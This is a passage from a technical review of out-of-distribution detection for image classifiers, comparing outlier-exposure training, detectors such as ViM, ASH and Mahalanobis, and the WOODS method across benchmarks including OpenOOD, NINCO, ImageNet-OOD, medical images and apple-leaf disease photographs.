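Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, avoid the most obvious overlap by using different classes for the training outliers and the test images. An earlier version of their benchmark let the two share classes, which they say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Their outliers for the CIFAR sets come from 597 ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet-200 treats 200 ImageNet-1K classes as familiar, and its outliers come from the other 800.

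The next table gives AUROC. For CIFAR, the near-novelty test sets are the other CIFAR set and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-novelty test sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The last column leaves out methods that only randomly alter the training pictures.

| Familiar set | Novelty | Softmax baseline | Outlier Exposure | Best method without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
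| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 89.0% | 94.5% |

Outlier Exposure has the best result on near novelty in all three cases and on far novelty in none. If a broad outlier set mainly taught a detector to reject plainly different images, the pattern should be the opposite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-novelty test sets for CIFAR, comes from ImageNet, as do the outliers.

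That explanation fits CIFAR-100 well but CIFAR-10 less well. On CIFAR-10, the outliers also raised AUROC on far novelty by more than five points, even though far novelty includes handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. On ImageNet-200, the most realistic of the three, the outliers raised AUROC by 1.5 points on near novelty and lowered it by 1.1 on far novelty. Zhang and colleagues left out ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect outliers that didn't overlap with the test images. When a thousand everyday classes are already familiar, even the full ImageNet has little left to supply both training outliers and test images.

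NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a cleaner test of new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues filled it with 5,879 pictures from 64 classes, leaving out doubtful cases and any picture in which a familiar object was even partly visible. More than half of the classes are species, so NINCO is also the nearest available evidence on wildlife monitoring. No study seems to have compared wildlife-camera detectors trained with and without a broad outlier set. NINCO is an imperfect substitute because people took its wildlife photographs deliberately, whereas an automatic camera often records only part of an animal in poor light.

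The best detector on NINCO measured distances between the features of a network pretrained on the full ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders, mostly as barn spiders. People also find these animals hard to tell apart, but the detector accepted 84% of doughnuts too, confusing them with bagels.

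The full ImageNet has a fur seal class, and a network trained to name all of its classes recognised 92% of the same pictures as fur seals. Pretraining had evidently exposed the network to the difference, but the detector's score didn't reflect it. Using fur seals as outliers might correct this error, because training would then reward separating them from sea lions. But the correction would depend on having fur seals in the training data, so it wouldn't show that the detector could reject a kind of seal missing from the collection.

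Pretraining seems to teach networks features that help them detect unfamiliar classes, whether or not those classes were in the pretraining data. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that appear in the full ImageNet with those that don't, and pretraining on the full ImageNet changed detection by similar amounts for both. Larger collections didn't necessarily help more. Several networks pretrained on larger web collections were more accurate on ImageNet-1K but worse at detection than the best network pretrained on the full ImageNet.

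Unfamiliar classes that look very similar to familiar ones remain extremely difficult to detect. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class, except for a black line across its hindwing. All 525 classifiers in the study by Galil and colleagues labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

Galil and colleagues also sorted new classes into levels of difficulty by each classifier's average confidence on 150 pictures per class, then tested the classifier on 50 others from each class. AUROC fell steadily as difficulty rose and was close to chance at the hardest level. The design accounts for some of this drop, because the hardest level groups the new classes on which each model was most confident. Even so, the detectors barely separated a large group of new classes from familiar ones.

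### New conditions

Fog, a new camera or an unusual angle changes how a familiar object looks. A designer might want the system to keep working in such conditions or to flag them, but either way it helps to know whether the detector is responding to an unfamiliar object or to a change in how a familiar one looks.

To separate the two, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* from 31,807 pictures in 637 classes of the full ImageNet. These pictures were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K, so the two sets look similar and differ mainly in subject. They left out all animals and plants, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, and pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violins and violas. They then tested nine detectors, none trained with outliers, on 13 networks.

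The table shows AUROC for four of the detectors. In the last column, the detector must score a photograph of a new class as more unfamiliar than a drawing or other artwork of a familiar class. ViM combines the classifier's raw scores with a measure of how unusual the image's features are, and ASH-B simplifies the features before scoring them.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImages pictures | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | New classes against familiar artwork |
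|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Highest raw score | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImages pictures, which differ from ImageNet's in both source and subject. On ImageNet-OOD that advantage disappears, and none of the nine detectors beats the baseline by even one point. All nine score artwork of familiar classes as more unfamiliar than images of new classes. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes therefore seems to come from detecting a different source or style.

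For example, ViM scored one picture of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still labeled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM scored it as more familiar than only 61.6% of those pictures. The researchers also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, for which no images were familiar. The detectors' scores for new classes were near chance, as they should have been, but the detectors still tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones.

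These detectors were trained without an outlier set, so the results don't show what ImageNet or LAION would have added. In principle, outliers that match the familiar images in style could make a detector rely more on subject. If the familiar images all share one style, a web collection full of drawings, snapshots and product shots could have the opposite effect.

### Faulty cameras, altered images and generated images

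Along with NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images that any detector should reject. They include plain black, white and grey pictures, which a covered lens or a broken sensor could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

Many detectors that did well on NINCO's photographs failed unit tests. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the distance-based Mahalanobis method accepted every black, white and grey picture, while the softmax baseline accepted none. ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis method each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

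Pretraining on the full ImageNet usually reduced failures but didn't reliably prevent them. After such pretraining, the same ConvNeXt network still accepted all the plain images with either method. Photographs are a poor source of examples for this fault because people rarely publish black frames, but a designer can generate as many plain images as needed or check for them with a few lines of code before the network runs.

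*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tests detectors on five kinds of change, again with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set. Besides new classes, the benchmark includes pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead a classifier, pictures of ImageNet classes made by two image generators, and photographs with severe noise, blur, snow or brightness. The fifth kind is a set of 2,000 photographs that each show at least two familiar objects. A system that must label each picture as either a knife or a hat, for instance, has no correct answer for a picture of both.

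The table gives AUROC for detectors on a vision transformer, a type of neural network. This version of the Mahalanobis detector averages its distances over all the network's layers. The combined detector fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores that several detectors give to familiar images, and flags images whose combination of scores is unusual.

| Kind of change | Softmax baseline | ViM | Mahalanobis, all layers | Combined detector |
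|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 90.6% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Misleading alterations | 58.5% | 56.9% | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| Generated images | 64.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 78.5% |
| Noise, blur, snow, brightness | 78.6% | 79.8% | 95.6% | 92.8% |
| Two familiar objects | 71.9% | 68.5% | 26.1% | 73.3% |
| Average | 72.9% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 84.4% |

ViM is excellent at detecting new classes but little better than guessing on misleading alterations and generated images. The Mahalanobis version handles alterations much better, but it rates pictures of two familiar objects as less unfamiliar than ordinary pictures. The combined detector performs more evenly across these kinds of images and needs no examples of unfamiliar ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues mostly avoided methods that train on outliers, partly because such training could fit a detector too closely to one kind of change.

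The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the effect of a broad outlier set, but such a set would probably help little outside the first row. A generated picture of a dog has the same subject as a photograph of a dog but a different origin, and a collection of real photographs contains no examples of that difference. LAION includes many images that aren't photographs, but it predates the spread of realistic generated images on the web. The benchmark's generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion 2, are old, so current generated images are probably harder to detect than the ones it tests.

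A broad collection contains plenty of pictures of two familiar objects, but training a detector to treat them as outliers would harm it, because they show only familiar objects.

### Diseased leaves

Specialist fields are a more practical test of whether ImageNet or LAION can stand in for all natural images, because a hospital or an orchard is unlikely to have its own large collection of unfamiliar images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compares training with and without outliers on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, which are either healthy or have one of four diseases. All versions start from a small network pretrained on ImageNet.

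The outliers are 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, which are not specifically related to leaves. The test images show cars and textures, intended as far novelty, and flowers, intended as near novelty. The table shows AUROC.

| Training | Outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
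| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-O | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-O | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | ImageNet-O | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to give high raw class scores to leaves and low ones to outliers. Using an extra class works better still, but Shah treats that result as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because the method requires labelled outliers from the start. This seems too cautious, since Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 pictures, also labelled as outliers, and none of the three methods trains on the test images.

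If we include the extra class, this is some of the best evidence that ordinary photographs can prepare a detector for a narrow field, since a small set of them was enough for almost perfect separation. Replacing softmax with separate outputs, so that every class could score low at once, also helped. It raised AUROC on flowers to 79.4% without any outliers, only about three points below Outlier Exposure.

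The softmax figure for flowers is uncertain because Shah gives it as both 41.5% and 58%. Reversing the order of the scores would turn the first figure into roughly the second. The baseline is weak either way. A more important limitation is that the images in the near test aren't very similar to the training data. An orchard's system would rarely have to reject a close-up of a flower, but it might well encounter a new leaf disease, insect damage or leaves from another kind of tree. The experiment doesn't show that ImageNet-O would help with these.

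The familiar photographs also share a source, so the leaf detector could be recognising that collection's style, as the road-scene detector trained only on Cityscapes did. Testing it on healthy apple leaves from another orchard would show whether it does the same.

### Medical images

Medical systems may need to reject badly prepared images, images of unfamiliar diseases, and pictures unrelated to medicine, such as a photograph of a cat. A broad photo collection contains unrelated pictures but is much less likely to contain the other two kinds. In *RODEO*, ImageNet outliers were barely better than noise for head scans.

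*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is a larger medical test, though it doesn't use auxiliary outlier sets like ImageNet. It applies 24 detectors to three classifiers, which identify dividing cells under a microscope, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The near-novelty images include cells from other cancers, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The far-novelty images include pictures of the inside of the bowel and scans of the heart.

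Detectors rank very differently here than on everyday photographs. The table compares the near-novelty AUROC of four detectors, using ImageNet-1K figures from Zhang and colleagues. MDSEns is a version of the Mahalanobis method that combines weighted distances from several layers.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Average of three medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Softmax baseline | 76.0% | 53.2% |
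| ViM | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| MDSEns | 49.7% | 96.1% |

MDSEns goes from chance-level to nearly perfect detection, but its medical score is misleading. It sets its weights using sample images from the unfamiliar datasets it later has to detect, and a hospital facing an unknown disease wouldn't have such samples. It also responds strongly to differences between scanners. Its performance fell sharply when the unfamiliar cells came from the same scanner and institution as the familiar ones and differed only in type.

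Confidence scores were worst at detecting unfamiliar instruments that resembled known ones. When the surgical classifier labelled a picture "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar pictures and 94% for pictures of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The methods based on class scores had an average AUROC of only 33.7% on the pig surgery dataset.

The classifiers for cells and surgical instruments started from ImageNet weights, so broad pretraining alone didn't make their confidence a reliable sign of familiarity. Gutbrod and colleagues didn't train versions without this pretraining, so their study can't show how much it helped.

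Human judgements of "near" and "far" novelty also do not reliably predict which inputs will be hard to detect. On the surgery test, ViM scored 81.1% on near novelty and 55.3% on far novelty. The classifier confidently assigned pictures of the bowel, which contain no surgical instruments, to its "no instrument" class. In Shah's experiment, most methods had about as much difficulty separating cars from apple leaves as separating flowers from apple leaves. A designer who chose outliers by how different they look to a person could therefore miss some that are difficult for the model.

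New conditions can be equally hard to detect when they don't affect the classifier's task. Moderate smoke in the surgical pictures often left the instruments visible, and Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to represent the instruments and mostly ignore the background. Training on outliers from the web would probably not change this unless they included something like surgical smoke. Similarly, ImageNet photographs barely helped detect manufacturing defects in the earlier tests.

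### Learning from images gathered in use

Instead of guessing what a system will meet, designers can install it, collect the images it receives and train the detector on those. Nobody has to label them. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, develop this idea into a method called WOODS. They describe the collected images as a mixture,

P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out,

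where P_in is the distribution of familiar images, P_out that of unfamiliar ones, and π the unknown share of unfamiliar images.

WOODS looks for the detector that accepts the fewest collected images while wrongly rejecting no more than about 5% of the labelled familiar images and keeping the classifier nearly as accurate as before. Suppose the system collects 1,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will accept about 855 of the 900 familiar ones. If one such detector accepts 915 images in total and another accepts 875, the first has accepted about 60 unfamiliar images and the second about 20. Counting acceptances is therefore enough to choose the better detector, even though nobody knows which images are unfamiliar.

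This argument works only if familiar images look the same in use as in training and there are enough unfamiliar images. The method's theoretical guarantee has an error term proportional to 1/π, where π is the fraction of images that are unfamiliar, so the term is a hundred times larger when one image in a thousand is unfamiliar than when one in ten is.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with a broad outlier set, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. They simulate the collected images with a mixture of nine familiar images for every unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar images in the mixture come either from the same dataset as the test images or from a broad set of 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar test images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. LSUN consists of scene photographs, which are cropped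 in one version of the dataset and shrunk in the other.

| Test images | Softmax, no outliers | Outlier Exposure, broad set unmixed | WOODS, broad set in mixture | WOODS, test dataset in mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.6% | 46.5% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 82.4% | 51.3% | 59.3% | 0.4% |
| LSUN, cropped | 66.5% | 20.1% | 15.0% | 0.9% |
| Textures | 83.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% | 17.9% |
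| Places365 | 82.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 37.9% |
| Average | 79.9% | 45.0% | 54.3% | 11.5% |

The broad set helps a good deal, but unlabelled examples from the test dataset help far more, even when they make up only a tenth of the mixture. The source of the outliers mattered more than the method. Outlier Exposure, which wrongly treats the whole mixture as unfamiliar, also improved, from an average of 73.6% with the broad set in the mixture to 18.9% with the test dataset (lower is better).

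This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of collecting images in use. Each detector in the last column had to learn only one fairly uniform dataset, such as house numbers, whereas a real camera would capture many kinds of unfamiliar things. Variety alone makes the task harder. WOODS trained on the broad set still accepted 55.5% of test pictures from that same set, so a mismatch between training and test images can't explain all of its errors. The detectors trained on the test dataset also made twice as many passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues exclude the shrunk LSUN pictures from their benchmark because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect.

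In a study of apple leaves, Shah trained WOODS on a roughly equal mixture of unlabelled leaves and the same ImageNet-O pictures. Its AUROC was 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers, below Outlier Exposure's in every case. This shows that not knowing which images are the outliers hurts detection, but it doesn't compare orchard images with a broad set, since both methods used ImageNet-O. WOODS was also difficult to train. In early runs, validation accuracy fell by 20% until Shah capped the weight on one of the constraints.

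A more basic problem arises when conditions change. If a car's training images show only dry roads and its collected images include snow, the limit on false alarms covers only the dry roads, so the detector can accept fewer collected images by rejecting every snowy street. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) examined a related weakness with handwritten digits, adding distorted digits and pictures of clothing to the collected images. A classifier trained with a version of WOODS was right on 97.9% of ordinary digits and 88.1% of distorted ones. The paper's own method, SCONE, adds a margin to the familiarity score to discourage the detector from rejecting known things that look different.

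None of these studies used images gathered by a deployed system. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses the same simulated design as WOODS and again includes the test dataset in the unlabelled mixture. A more informative experiment would train one detector on a month of images from a real camera and another on ImageNet or LAION, then test both on kinds of object that first appeared the following month. The first month's images can't contain every kind of object the camera later records, so they too would be an incomplete sample of unfamiliar inputs, though probably a more relevant one.
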